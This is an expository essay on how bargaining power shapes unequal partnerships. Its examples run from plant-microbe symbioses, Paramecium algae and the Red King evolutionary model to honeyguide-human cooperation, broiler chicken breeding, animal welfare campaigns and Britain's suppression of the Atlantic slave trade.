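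Fixing nitrogen takes a lot of energy, so it isn't obvious why the bacteria do it. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* gives two reasons to expect some strains not to fix any. Plants pick up their bacteria from the soil instead of inheriting them, so a strain can prosper even if its host does badly. And one plant usually houses several strains, so a strain that fixes no nitrogen can live on the plant's carbon while others supply the nitrogen.

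One explanation is that plants cut off nodules that fix no nitrogen. Biologists call this a *host sanction*, without implying intention. To test the idea, experimenters need to stop the bacteria (rhizobia) from fixing nitrogen without changing the bacteria themselves. They replace the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen that contains almost no nitrogen. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues used this method on soybeans and found that rhizobia reproduced less in the nodules where they could not fix nitrogen. They suggested that the plant had reduced the nodules' oxygen supply.

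Other experimenters have divided a plant's roots and given only one part the argon mixture. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand*, a review of this work, reports that nodules on the treated part quickly stop growing. Because the effect is local, a general decline in the plant's health probably doesn't explain it. Longer treatment also made some nodules age early and reduced the fitness of the bacteria inside them.

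A further experiment, *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, stopped fixation in a relative of alfalfa in three ways. Some plants received mutant bacteria that lacked a working copy of a gene needed for fixation, some received normal bacteria but grew in argon, and some received normal bacteria and then large amounts of nitrogen fertiliser. The paper reports changes that suggest sanctions in all three groups, including in how the plants allocated carbon and how many bacteria the nodules held.

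The fertilised plants matter most for the question of protection. Their bacteria worked normally and could still get nitrogen from the air, but the plants had another source of it. If these plants respond in the same way, the response does not depend on whether the bacteria have cheated. A plant that stops feeding useless partners will also stop feeding cooperative ones once it no longer needs them, like an employer who feeds a labourer only while there is work to do.

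The evidence for sanctions is mixed. The review of nitrogen demand cites experiments on soybean and *Medicago* in which mutants that fixed no nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less inside the nodule. In *Medicago*, the bacteria that fix nitrogen can no longer multiply, so any reproductive penalty has to fall on the undifferentiated bacteria that share the nodule with them. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* reports that legumes form more and larger nodules with preferred strains, but that it is less clear whether they actively penalise poor performers afterwards. A plant might also send less carbon to an unproductive nodule as a side effect of how it distributes sugar. That would matter for explaining how sanctions evolved, but the bacteria would still lose the same amount of food.

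### Roots and fungi

Most land plants also give sugars and fats to fungi that grow into their roots and get phosphorus in return. These fungi have more bargaining power than rhizobia do, because one fungus can connect to several plants at once. In 2011 Kiers and another group of colleagues reported that plants sent more carbon to the fungi that supplied more phosphorus, and that fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon. Because both sides had other possible partners, neither could force the other to stay in the exchange.

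This was close to what market theory predicts, but later work suggests the pattern is less general. Florian Walder and Marcel van der Heijden argued in 2015 that reciprocal rewards explain the exchange in some plant-fungus pairings but not others. How much each side needs a nutrient, and how much it has to spare, may affect the flow as much as rewards do. So the fungi show that a small partner with several outlets can get better terms, but they are weak evidence that it usually does.

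### Living inside a host

A symbiont that lives inside another organism's cells has far fewer options. Keeling and McCutcheon (2017), in *Endosymbiosis*, question whether such relationships are free of power struggles, though biologists have often assumed that both sides benefit, especially when the symbiont makes food for its host. Their doubt extends to the organelles of complex cells, such as mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. Richards and Moran (2024), in *Symbiosis*, likewise write that selection often pushes each partner in directions that harm the other, and that symbionts can end up trapped.

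Weevils of the genus *Sitophilus* are a stark example, described in National Geographic's account of research led by Aurelien Vigneron. A young adult weevil needs the bacteria in its body for about a week, to make the building blocks of its hard outer shell, and their numbers grow rapidly. Once the shell is complete, the weevil breaks the bacteria down and reuses their molecules. The bacterial population rises and falls over about two weeks. Although the bacteria are extremely useful to the weevil, they have nothing to withhold from it after the shell is built.

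#### Do the algae in *Paramecium* gain anything?

To tell whether a symbiont benefits, one has to know how it would do alone. Many symbionts can no longer live alone, but some of the green algae in *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, still can. Asari and Kodama (2026), in *Mitochondrial density and cell area changes in the ciliate Paramecium bursaria*, put the number of algae in one host at about 700. The algae give the host sugar and oxygen, and the host gives them nitrogen and carbon dioxide. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* cites an estimate that the algae release 57 per cent of the carbon they fix to the host.

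Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, grew hosts and algae together and apart at several light levels. In the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they reproduced. In the brightest light, hosts with algae grew 5.0 times as fast as hosts without them when food was scarce, and 2.1 times as fast when it was plentiful.

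The algae did not share in this gain. Algae grown alone in a culture medium became more numerous as the light increased. Inside hosts, their total number peaked at a lower light level and then fell, so symbiosis harmed them most where it benefited the host most. Lowe and colleagues found no light level at which both sides were better off.

The free algae thrived in bright light, so control by the host is a likelier cause than light damage. In bright light each alga produces more sugar, so the host can meet its needs with fewer algae and use less nitrogen to maintain them. The algae inside hosts also used light less efficiently than free algae at every light level tested, which is a typical sign of nutrient shortage. This suggests that the host was restricting their nitrogen, although Lowe and colleagues could not measure the nitrogen flow directly.

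Some algae escaped and established small free-living populations, perhaps when a host died or expelled them. This happened mainly in dim light, where the host gained nothing from keeping them. In bright light, where the algae would have gained most from living alone, the experimenters found no escaped algae. So the algae could leave only when the host lost nothing by it, which gave them no bargaining power.

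Each measurement came from three replicate cultures, and the experiment left out the predators and parasites from which a host in a pond might protect its algae. Christopher Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that such protection might make the relationship more worthwhile for the algae in nature. Lowe nevertheless told the Microbiology Society, in *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?*, that the supposed mutualism was almost certainly exploitation.

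Other specialists still call this symbiosis a mutualism. Asari and Kodama (2026) do so, pointing to the nutrients that pass in both directions. Kodama and Fujishima also call it a mutualism in *Effects of the Symbiotic Chlorella variabilis on the Host Ciliate Paramecium bursaria* (2024), and note that each alga lives in a compartment that protects it from the host's digestive system. The disagreement is partly about the baseline. Living in such a compartment is better than being digested for an alga that a *Paramecium* has already swallowed, but Lowe and colleagues compare the alga inside a host with one that no host has swallowed. Gauthier's example of masters and slaves raises the same problem, since a deal can look beneficial to the weaker side only because the stronger side created the alternative.

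The result may not hold for every such pair. Minter, Lowe and colleagues (2018), in *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis*, found that dependence varied between different combinations of *Paramecium* and alga. Kamal, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Environment-dependent mutualism–parasitism transitions in the incipient symbiosis*, describe another single-celled host and alga whose relationship shifts between mutualism and parasitism with the environment. In a social amoeba that carries bacteria, the study *Context dependence in the symbiosis* concluded that both sides can frequently benefit. Living inside a host can therefore benefit the guest, but the *Paramecium* experiment shows that a relationship can be stable, and involve a real exchange, while leaving the weaker partner worse off than it would be alone.

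### The Red King model

Most of these cases suggest that a partner's share depends on what it can do to the other. In *The Red King effect*, Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann (2003) argued that the speed at which each species evolves also matters, and that the slower species in a mutualism can get the larger share. Biologists had long thought that faster evolution was an advantage, since a parasite and its host have to keep adapting to each other. They called this the Red Queen effect, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

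In the version set out by Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, members of two species meet in pairs, and each is either generous or selfish. If at least one is generous, both get a benefit worth 2. Producing it costs 1, which the generous partner pays alone or which two generous partners split. If both are selfish, neither gets anything. The payoffs to each individual are:

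| | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Selfish | 2 | 0 |

Each would prefer to be selfish with a generous partner, but being generous to a selfish one still beats getting nothing. Let x be the share of the first species that is generous, and y the share of the second. In the first species, a generous individual gets 1 + 0.5y on average and a selfish one gets 2y, a difference of 1 − 1.5y. The model assumes that the more successful type spreads in proportion to its advantage:

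dx/dt = r₁x(1 − x)(1 − 1.5y)

dy/dt = r₂y(1 − y)(1 − 1.5x)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the speeds at which the two species evolve. Selfishness spreads in a species when more than two thirds of the *other* species is generous, and generosity spreads when less than two thirds is. From all but a few finely balanced starting points, one species ends up entirely selfish, getting 2 per meeting, and the other entirely generous, getting 1.

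Suppose that half of each species is generous at the start and that one species evolves eight times as fast as the other. Generous individuals do better in both species, so generosity begins to spread in both. By the time the fast species is two thirds generous, the slow one has moved only from 50 to about 51 per cent. From then on, selfish individuals do better in the slow species, which ends up entirely selfish, while the fast one becomes entirely generous. Bergstrom and Lachmann explain in a book chapter, also published in 2003, that slow evolution in effect prevents a species from changing its behaviour quickly and so lets it commit to a threat. The fast species adapts to a partner that is not going to change soon.

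The fast species gets the larger share from some other starting points. If 80 per cent of each species is generous, selfish individuals do better in both, and the fast species becomes selfish first. With a very large difference in speed, the slow species gets the larger share whenever less than two thirds of it is generous at the start, which happens two thirds of the time if every starting point is equally likely.

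Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) note in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations* that the slow species has this advantage only if each partner gets more than 1 when both are generous. In the table, each gets 1.5. If each got only 0.5, perhaps because two generous partners got in each other's way, the threshold would fall from two thirds to 40 per cent, and a very slow species would win from only 40 per cent of starting points.

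The number of partners can also reverse the result. Because many ants may tend a single caterpillar, Gokhale and Traulsen extended the model from pairs to groups. With 20 players and the same benefit and cost, the threshold falls to about 6 per cent. A few generous individuals are then enough to produce the benefit, and almost any starting mix rewards whichever species becomes selfish first, so the *faster* species wins from most starting points. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found that rewards and unequal payoffs can also shift the advantage from one side to the other.

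Bergstrom and Lachmann also assumed infinitely large populations with no mutation, so whichever species got the larger share would keep it for ever. Veller and colleagues allowed for small populations and occasional mutations, which sometimes move a pair of species from one outcome to the other. When k was 1.5, a species that evolved slowly because of weak selection had an advantage in the short run but a disadvantage in the long run. Weak selection made it easier for the species to drift out of its favourable position. Differences in generation time had almost no effect in the long run. But in large populations under strong selection, these switches would take so long that the original result is more relevant.

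Hosts usually have longer generations than the microbes inside them, so the simplest version of the model would tend to favour the host, which is often the stronger side already. This is weak evidence, because the result reverses easily. The model also lets each side leave the other with nothing by being selfish when the other is selfish too, a power that many symbionts lack. An alga whose host can ration its nitrogen or digest it has no comparable threat, and evolving slowly would not give it one.

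## Honeyguides and farm animals: how people treat species useful to them

The algae inside *Paramecium* make food for their host and cannot leave while they are useful to it. Farm animals are in a similar position with people. The greater honeyguide, a small brown bird of sub-Saharan Africa, is also useful to people because it leads them to wild bees' nests, but nobody owns it and it can fly away at any time. Comparing it with farm animals helps to separate what an animal gains by being useful from what it gains by being free to leave.

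### Leading people to honey

Honeyguides eat beeswax. They are good at finding bees' nests but struggle to get into them. Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate* reports that the nests are often in crevices high in trees and that the bees can sting a honeyguide to death. People can calm the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe, but they have trouble finding it. So the bird chatters at a person, flies from tree to tree towards a nest, and waits. People take the honey, and the bird eats wax from the opened nest. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) reports that a Portuguese missionary observed this in what is now Mozambique as early as 1588.

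Hunters also call the birds. Yao hunters in northern Mozambique use a loud trill followed by a grunt, which they learn from their fathers. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg tested this call against other sounds in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016). According to Gizmodo, Claire Spottiswoode walked with two hunters for 15 minutes at a time and played a recording every seven seconds. The recording was either the Yao call, a hunter shouting arbitrary words, or the call of another bird species. The Yao call raised the chance of being guided from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the chance of finding a nest this way from 17 to 54 per cent.

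Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania whistle instead. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023), in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, played both calls in both places, on 75 half-hour walks in Tanzania and 77 quarter-hour walks in Mozambique. These are the shares of walks on which a honeyguide offered to guide:

| Sound played | Tanzania | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
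| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| A hunter calling his own name | 26.1% | 50% |

The sounds faded at similar rates in the two landscapes, so the birds had probably learned which call local hunters use. People therefore have to use the call that local birds answer. Spottiswoode and Wood estimate that a hunter in the Hadza region would find 2.8 nests an hour by whistling and 1.2 by trilling. Hunters' calls also vary by region within Mozambique, and hunters who move to another village seem to adopt its calls, according to allAfrica's *Mozambique: Study Shows Humans and Honeyguides Speak in Local Dialects*.

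Hunters would lose a lot if the birds stopped helping them. In earlier fieldwork, Hadza hunters found 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. Wood, Pontzer and colleagues (2014) put the increase at 560 per cent in *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions*. They also found that the birds led men to nests with more honey, and estimated that the Hadza got 8 to 10 per cent of their diet with honeyguides' help.

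### Wax as payment

How well hunters reward honeyguides depends on more than how much the birds help them. Yao hunters consistently reward the birds, though the amount varies, and some set out chunks of wax on beds of leaves. The Hadza whom Wood and colleagues studied instead hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep the bird hungry, so that it would guide them again.

Other groups do this too. Laltaika (2021), in *Understanding the mutualistic interaction between greater honeyguides and four co-existing human cultures*, interviewed men from four honey-hunting groups in northern Tanzania:

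| Group | Say they withhold wax | Say the bird must eventually get a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 97% | 86% |
| Ndorobo | 75% | 100% |
| Sonjo | 62% | 87% |
| Maasai | 33% | 100% |

Most of these men want to delay the bird's reward rather than deny it. Some Ndorobo hunters pretend not to see the first nest and keep walking, and the bird typically leads them to others. When asked what happens if the bird gets no reward, 84 per cent said it would lead them to more nests, and only one man said it would go away. These interviews record what hunters say they do and what they believe about the birds, which may differ from how the birds behave.

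Yao hunters believe that a honeyguide they fail to reward will show them fewer nests in future and may lead them to a dangerous animal instead. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, looked for evidence that unrewarded birds lead people to dangerous animals. In 2018, four of 108 guided walks with a clear destination ended at an animal other than bees, three at snakes and one at a dead mammal. This was no more common after walks on which the bird had received no wax. The evidence is weak, because the comparison used only 11 walks and the researchers could not be sure that they had met the same bird twice. They think the birds had most likely misremembered where a nest was. They add that the belief in punishment may still benefit honeyguides, because it encourages people to reward them.

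The Hadza and the Yao could both be right about unrewarded birds, because a hungry bird may guide again the same morning but give up after months without a reward. Spottiswoode and Wood note that young honeyguides try to guide people within weeks of fledging, and that experience with people can strengthen or weaken the habit. But concealment hasn't driven the birds away from the Hadza, since the birds answered the Hadza whistle on four walks out of five. Brian Wood commented in *Hadza foragers say hungry honeyguides lead them to more honey* (2014) that cooperation can persist when one party manipulates the other.

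### What the freedom to leave secures

One likely reason honeyguides are rewarded so unreliably, despite their value to hunters, is that each bird is easy to replace. A hunter loses 2.8 nests an hour if *no* bird will guide him, but much less if one bird gives up and another answers his next whistle. Some of the loss also falls on other hunters who would have met the same bird later.

Suppose guiding takes a bird one unit of effort and a meal of wax is worth ten. The bird gains from guiding as long as it gets its meal more than one time in ten. Hunters who rewarded it one time in five would keep its help and most of the gains. Because the birds are free to leave, hunters must reward them often enough to keep them guiding. Any reward beyond that depends on competition between hunters, or on customs and beliefs like those of the Yao.

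The minimum still matters because a honeyguide that leaves keeps its territory, its mates and its other food. A hunter who cheats it has wasted its morning, but he can't confine it, force it to guide or choose its mates. Its disagreement point is roughly the life it would have had without people, and people can do little to make that life worse by refusing to cooperate.

People can also leave the partnership. Spottiswoode and Wood list beekeeping, cheap sugar, urbanisation and the exclusion of people from protected areas as threats to it. When hunters stop following honeyguides, the birds lose the wax they got from them, much as the fertilised plants in the last section appeared to cut back on bacteria they no longer needed. But honeyguides also try to guide in regions where people rarely follow, so they can evidently live without the partnership.

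Cooperation between people and honeyguides doesn't make either of them kind to others. Hunters usually reach the honey by cutting down the tree. Bees' stings once deterred people, but smoke removed most of that deterrent. People's interest in future honey gives the bees some protection. Laltaika found that 66 per cent of Maasai respondents and 54 per cent of Ndorobo respondents used methods besides smoke to calm bees, especially a fungus, and commonly chose them because they harm the bees less. Ndorobo hunters also recognise ownership of wild nests, which gives an owner a reason to leave the colony alive.

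The honeyguide itself lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Its chick hatches with sharp hooks on its beak and kills its foster siblings within days. The siblings have nothing to offer a honeyguide and cannot resist or leave.

### Chickens bred for growth

A hunter needs a honeyguide's cooperation in a way that a farmer doesn't need a chicken's. The chicken is useful because it grows, which it does without deciding to, and the farmer benefits by killing it.

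Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta measured how much breeders have changed what the bird contributes. They raised a 2005 commercial strain, the Ross 308, alongside two strains of meat chicken kept by the university, one not selectively bred since 1957 and the other not since 1978. According to The Poultry Site's *Growth, Efficiency and Yield of Commercial Broilers from 1957, 1978 and 2005* (2014), they put 180 chicks of each strain in four pens and gave all of them a modern diet, so differences between the strains came mainly from breeding rather than better feed.

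After 56 days the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams on average, the 1978 birds 1,808 grams and the 2005 birds 4,202 grams, according to the University of Alberta. The newest strain was 4.6 times as heavy as the oldest, a fairly steady increase of just over 3 per cent a year for 48 years. The feed needed for each unit of growth fell by half over the same period, Meat+Poultry reports.

Breeders achieved this by choosing which birds would reproduce. A hen has about 120 offspring a year and a male closer to 1,000, so breeders can keep a few of the best and discard the rest. This is a kind of partner choice, but only the breeder can choose, whereas a honeyguide can ignore a hunter who gives the wrong call.

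Breeders' selection goals also determine which of a bird's problems they have a reason to fix. If rapid growth makes a bird's legs hurt, the pain matters commercially only when the bird eats less, grows more slowly or dies before slaughter. If the bird reaches its target weight despite the pain, the breeder counts it as a success. The Poultry Site mentions that selection for performance has had some unintended consequences that future breeding programmes may need to address, and producers have an interest in addressing the ones that cost them money.

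### Was domestication a bargain?

Stephen Budiansky defended a more favourable view of domestication in *The Covenant of the Wild* (1992). On this view, domestication involved more than people capturing and subduing wild animals. Some animals did better near human settlements, where they found food and protection from predators, and the ones that tolerated people left more descendants. In return, people got meat, milk, wool and labour. The descendants of those animals are now far more numerous than they would have been in the wild, so the arrangement has served them well in evolutionary terms.

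This is a plausible account of how domestication began, at least for some species. The first animals to feed around a camp could presumably leave, as a honeyguide can, so people who treated them too badly would have lost them. That limit disappeared once people controlled the animals' movement and breeding, so the account doesn't extend to a chicken in a shed. People can now change the terms whenever they like, and the descendants of those first animals can neither object nor leave. Even if the original terms were fair, this is a poor example of a bargain.

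We also can't tell from the size of a population whether the animals are better off, and producers don't aim for a large population anyway. Producing 4.2 tonnes of live chicken at 56 days takes 1,000 birds of the 2005 strain or about 4,640 of the 1957 strain. Breeding for growth therefore reduced the number of chickens raised for a given amount of meat. The total number alive depends on how much chicken people want to eat and how cheaply producers can supply it.

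A defender can reply that a farmed chicken would otherwise never have lived, so its life benefits it if that life is worth living. This is a fair point about animals on good farms, but it depends on how well the animals live, which the bargain was supposed to secure. A producer would have no reason under the bargain to raise better-off animals if he would earn more from animals whose lives were not worth living.

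### Rights for cows but none for squirrels

Most mutual advantage theorists have followed Gauthier in leaving animals out of the contract, but the theory can be adapted to give some of them rights. It could grant rights to any being that meets three conditions: it responds to how others treat it, it can impose a loss on those who treat it badly, and that loss is greater than what they gain by doing so. Withholding a benefit counts as imposing a loss.

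Many dogs have some protection because they can respond to mistreatment in ways their owners want to avoid. A beaten dog may avoid its owner, refuse to work or bite a child, so people have a reason to feed dogs properly and not abuse them. A dog can also, in a loose sense, negotiate further terms by refusing something until its owner finds it easier to give way. A laboratory dog loses these protections if the experimenter can confine it and the benefit depends on harming it.

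The argument gives cows weaker rights than honeyguides. A cow doesn't deliberately withhold milk from a cruel farmer, but a starving or diseased cow produces little, so cows have rights to food, health care and protection from predators for as long as providing them is worth the cost. These rights lapse if a drought makes the cost too high. An animal kept for meat has no right to life, because people have to kill it to get the benefit. Squirrels have no direct rights at all, because they provide almost nothing that they could withhold and can't stop being a nuisance in return for good treatment.

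Describing what the cow gets as a right adds very little to her protection. A farmer who wants milk already has a reason to provide everything on the list, much as he has a reason to oil a tractor. The list also leaves out whatever matters to the cow without affecting her yield, such as the company of her calf. Breeders can also reduce what a farmer has to provide. A farm animal's only defense against poor conditions is that it produces less under them, and breeders can select animals that keep producing. The 2005 chickens needed half as much feed as the 1957 birds to gain each kilogram.

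Squirrels have no rights under this argument, but most live freely because they never meet anyone with a commercial reason to confine them. When an animal is useful, people have a reason to keep it alive but also a reason to control it. An animal that people have no use for and leave alone may well live better than a useful one they own.

The same contractarian argument also allows for indirect protection by advocates. Pets get this from their owners, at least against strangers. Animals in general get weaker protection from the widespread dislike of cruelty. But most people who dislike cruelty object to harm that is unnecessary or out of proportion to its benefit, and they accept a good deal of harm that has a use. A cage that makes eggs cheaper has a use, so dislike of cruelty may not be enough to get rid of it.

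### Welfare laws and cage-free promises

Welfare laws and cage-free campaigns target practices like these, which hurt animals and save producers money. Campaigners ask supermarkets, restaurant chains and food manufacturers to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. These companies risk losing customers and damaging their reputations if they refuse.

Suppose that buying eggs from caged hens saves a chain 10 units a year. That saving is the same however much the hens suffer. If campaigners can credibly threaten the chain with 15 units of lost business, it does better to stop buying those eggs. The hens' welfare affects the chain's decision only through the people who care about it.

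A promise costs the company little until it falls due, when the company compares the two figures again. If public attention has moved on and breaking the promise would cost only 5 units, the company saves money by going back on it. The share of companies that have actually changed their suppliers is therefore a much better measure of what hens have gained than the number of promises. A legal ban depends less on public attention, because inspectors can enforce it after the campaign ends. It also stops producers within the country from using cages to undercut those who don't, but imported eggs from caged hens can still undercut them unless the ban covers imports too.

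Producers and advocates have tended to improve different aspects of farm animals' lives. Producers' own interests are enough to explain why the animals get regular feed and treatment for diseases that would reduce output. Those interests do not explain well why producers give up cages, since a producer who expected to earn more without cages would not need a law or a campaign to persuade him. Consumers who pay extra for cage-free eggs give some producers a commercial reason to change, but those consumers are acting as advocates.

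Advocates also have to choose which practices to oppose, and a hen benefits only where they succeed. A cage-free rule gives her more room to move but does not change how breeders select her, how many eggs they expect from her or when the producer kills her. Each of those would need its own law or campaign.

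## The Atlantic slave trade and Britain's campaign to end it

Between the early sixteenth century and the 1860s, ships from Europe and the Americas took about 12.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic, and nearly two million of them died on the way. British ships carried almost half of the captives who crossed between 1660 and 1807. Parliament then banned British subjects from the trade, and for the next sixty years British governments tried to stop other countries' ships as well. Campaigners against the trade came to have the support of the world's strongest navy.

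### Credit and pawns at Old Calabar

The slave trade needed cooperation between merchants who shared neither a language nor a court. At Old Calabar, a port in what is now south-eastern Nigeria, British captains handed over their goods before they received any captives. African merchants, many of them Efik, sent the goods inland, bought captives and brought them to the coast. This could take a long time, and a merchant who already had the goods might never deliver. Lovejoy and Richardson (1999), in *Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History*, trace how the two sides adapted their institutions to such risks over about a century.

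One safeguard was the *pawn*, a person held as security for a debt. According to a 2021 summary of *Trust, Pawnship, and Atlantic History*, the pawns were servants or relatives of the African merchant, who got them back when he delivered the captives. If he didn't deliver, the captain could take the pawns instead. Sailors could also serve as pawns when the British owed goods, according to the history website Slavery and Remembrance.

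Each side could also punish the other. When British captains seized free people of the town, the townspeople might confiscate British goods or seize English sailors. Ekpe, a men's religious society that had become the town's main political power, enforced debts. It could punish a merchant who defrauded a European by selling him and his family into slavery. It could also stop a British ship from leaving if the captain had not paid the town's duties or was carrying off pawns. Reputation helped too, as it had among the Maghribi merchants. Some leading families also sent their sons to Liverpool for schooling.

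These arrangements made a very large trade workable. The Bight of Biafra, the coast that includes Old Calabar, supplied few of the trade's captives before the 1740s but nearly a fifth by the end of the century. Pawns were only one way to secure credit, however. Lovejoy and Richardson (2001) report that Europeans apparently held none at Bonny, an even larger slaving port on the same coast.

British and Efik merchants both profited. Imbua, in *Old Calabar merchants and the off-shore British community, 1650–1750*, argues that the Efik middlemen gained too much from the trade to be called its helpless victims. They could withhold goods or deal with other captains, and they had a society that could detain a ship. Repeated dealing, retaliation and third-party enforcement worked much as the theory of cooperation predicts, and they helped the merchants sell more people.

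A pawn and a captive might be held on the same ship, equally unable to escape, but the pawn had relatives on shore who could stop the ship from sailing. Some captains sailed with pawns anyway. Others avoided the trouble this would cause by trading their pawns to another ship for slaves or less valuable pawns. The captives' relatives were usually far inland and had no influence over Ekpe or the captain.

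### Treaties, payments and force

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was fighting most of the other slave-trading countries and would have attacked their ships in any case. In peacetime it had no right to stop a foreign merchant ship, so it needed each government's consent. It sought treaties letting either country's warships search the other's merchant ships and creating courts, with judges from both countries, to try any ship they seized. Britain also wanted these courts to condemn ships equipped for slaving but with no captives on board yet.

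Britain paid for some early agreements. In 1815 Portugal agreed to stop slave trading north of the equator, and Britain gave it £300,000 for ships the navy had seized and cancelled the rest of a loan. In 1817 Britain agreed to pay Spain £400,000, and Spain promised to stop the trade north of the equator at once and everywhere from 1820. Neither payment ended the trade. Some captains avoided the patrols by switching flags, often to the flag of the United States, which did not let British warships search its ships until 1862.

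*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) describes how the campaign escalated after 1835. The navy had previously kept an average of fewer than ten ships off West Africa, but by the mid-1840s it had about thirty there. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and within months Brazil moved to enforce its own ban on slave imports.

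Britain was more careful with countries that could fight back. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were entitled to fly it, but withdrew the claim when the United States objected. In 1845 it suspended a search agreement with France after French protests. In 1858 it gave up searches in Cuban waters because it feared the United States might seize the island. A captive's chance of rescue therefore depended partly on the strength of the country whose flag the ship flew.

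*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, describes the resulting agreements as one of the first international treaty regimes, founded on the idea of enforcing a humanitarian rule with military force if necessary. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same campaign that liberals should use force sparingly.

Historians commonly estimate that the navy captured about 1,600 slave ships and freed about 150,000 people between 1808 and 1860. By Kaufmann and Pape's figures, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 captives per decade from 1811 to 1850, or about 2.1 million in all. That is roughly one person freed for every fourteen shipped, though the periods differ slightly. Most of the freed captives could not go home. British officials landed many of them in Sierra Leone, apprenticed the children to settlers, enlisted some of the men as soldiers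 and sent thousands of people to the Caribbean as indentured labourers.

Closing the markets probably did far more to end the trade than catching ships did. Brazil's slave imports collapsed soon after 1850, and Cuba, the last large importer, banned further imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest. The campaign therefore most helped the people whom slavers would otherwise have shipped after 1850, and came too late for those shipped in its first forty years.

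### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Drawing on earlier histories, they put British deaths at about 5,000, mainly from disease in the West Africa Squadron and the army garrisons on the coast. They put the economic cost at about 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, which they reached by adding up eight kinds of loss:

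| Loss to Britain, 1808–67 | Yearly share of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade itself and supplies for it | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |

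These lines add up to 1.95 per cent, but the article gives a total of 1.78. The article doesn't explain the difference, which equals the line for exports to West Africa. Those exports may overlap with supplies for the slave trade.

The patrols, treaties and courts account for less than a thirtieth of the total cost. Most of the rest is business that Britain lost by giving up its own slave trade and then slavery in its colonies. Estimates of that loss depend on how much of the business Britain would otherwise have kept. They may also be too high if they count lost sales instead of lost profits, since merchants could put their ships and money to other uses. The British share of world sugar production did fall sharply, from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850, while countries that went on importing slaves expanded. Even half of Kaufmann and Pape's estimate would be a far larger share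 of income than rich countries now spend on foreign aid.

### Why governments kept paying

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's willingness to accept these losses mainly to Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England, such as the Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. They don't think Britain acted because its people had come to care about everyone equally, since most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century and did nothing about it. Many Dissenters saw the planters, the aristocracy and the established Church as one corrupt power that also oppressed them at home. They expected God to punish England if it tolerated slavery, and a loss of trade seemed unimportant compared with that danger.

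Committed abolitionists were always a minority in Parliament, with about thirty reliable votes in the Commons before 1806. They won through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two factions trade votes on each other's favourite issues, but the abolitionists agreed on little except slavery and so had few votes to offer. Each main party still gained popularity by helping them, and found this easier than giving way to the other. In 1807, banning the slave trade let conservatives respond to a popular campaign without letting more people vote. For the Whigs, the more reform-minded party, it was the reform that met the least resistance.

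After 1832, when many more middle-class men could vote, Dissenters made up about a fifth of the electorate. The gap between the two main parties never exceeded 16 percentage points in elections from 1835 to 1857, so neither party could safely offend Dissenters. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to cut the duties on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it, and the government fell.

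The captives' advocates did not always win. In 1846, while Britain was paying its navy to stop slave ships, Parliament equalised the sugar duties. This gave British consumers cheaper sugar, but their purchases increased the demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba and made slave voyages profitable. By the late 1840s slavers were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s.

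Votes on whether to end the patrols offer some evidence about motives. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan, who found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, mainly explained support for the patrols. This is compatible with Kaufmann and Pape's account, since some members voted from conviction and party leaders had reason to fear voters who shared that conviction. Neither finding shows that another campaign with equally sincere supporters would succeed, because Britain's depended so much on how evenly the parties were matched. Kaufmann and Pape caution that they built their theory from this one case and so cannot test it on the same evidence.

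#### Did abolition pay?

The historian Eric Williams, later the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that ending the slave trade and slavery served British capitalism. If he was right, Britain gave up something it no longer needed, and the captives' advocates succeeded because powerful interests had changed sides.

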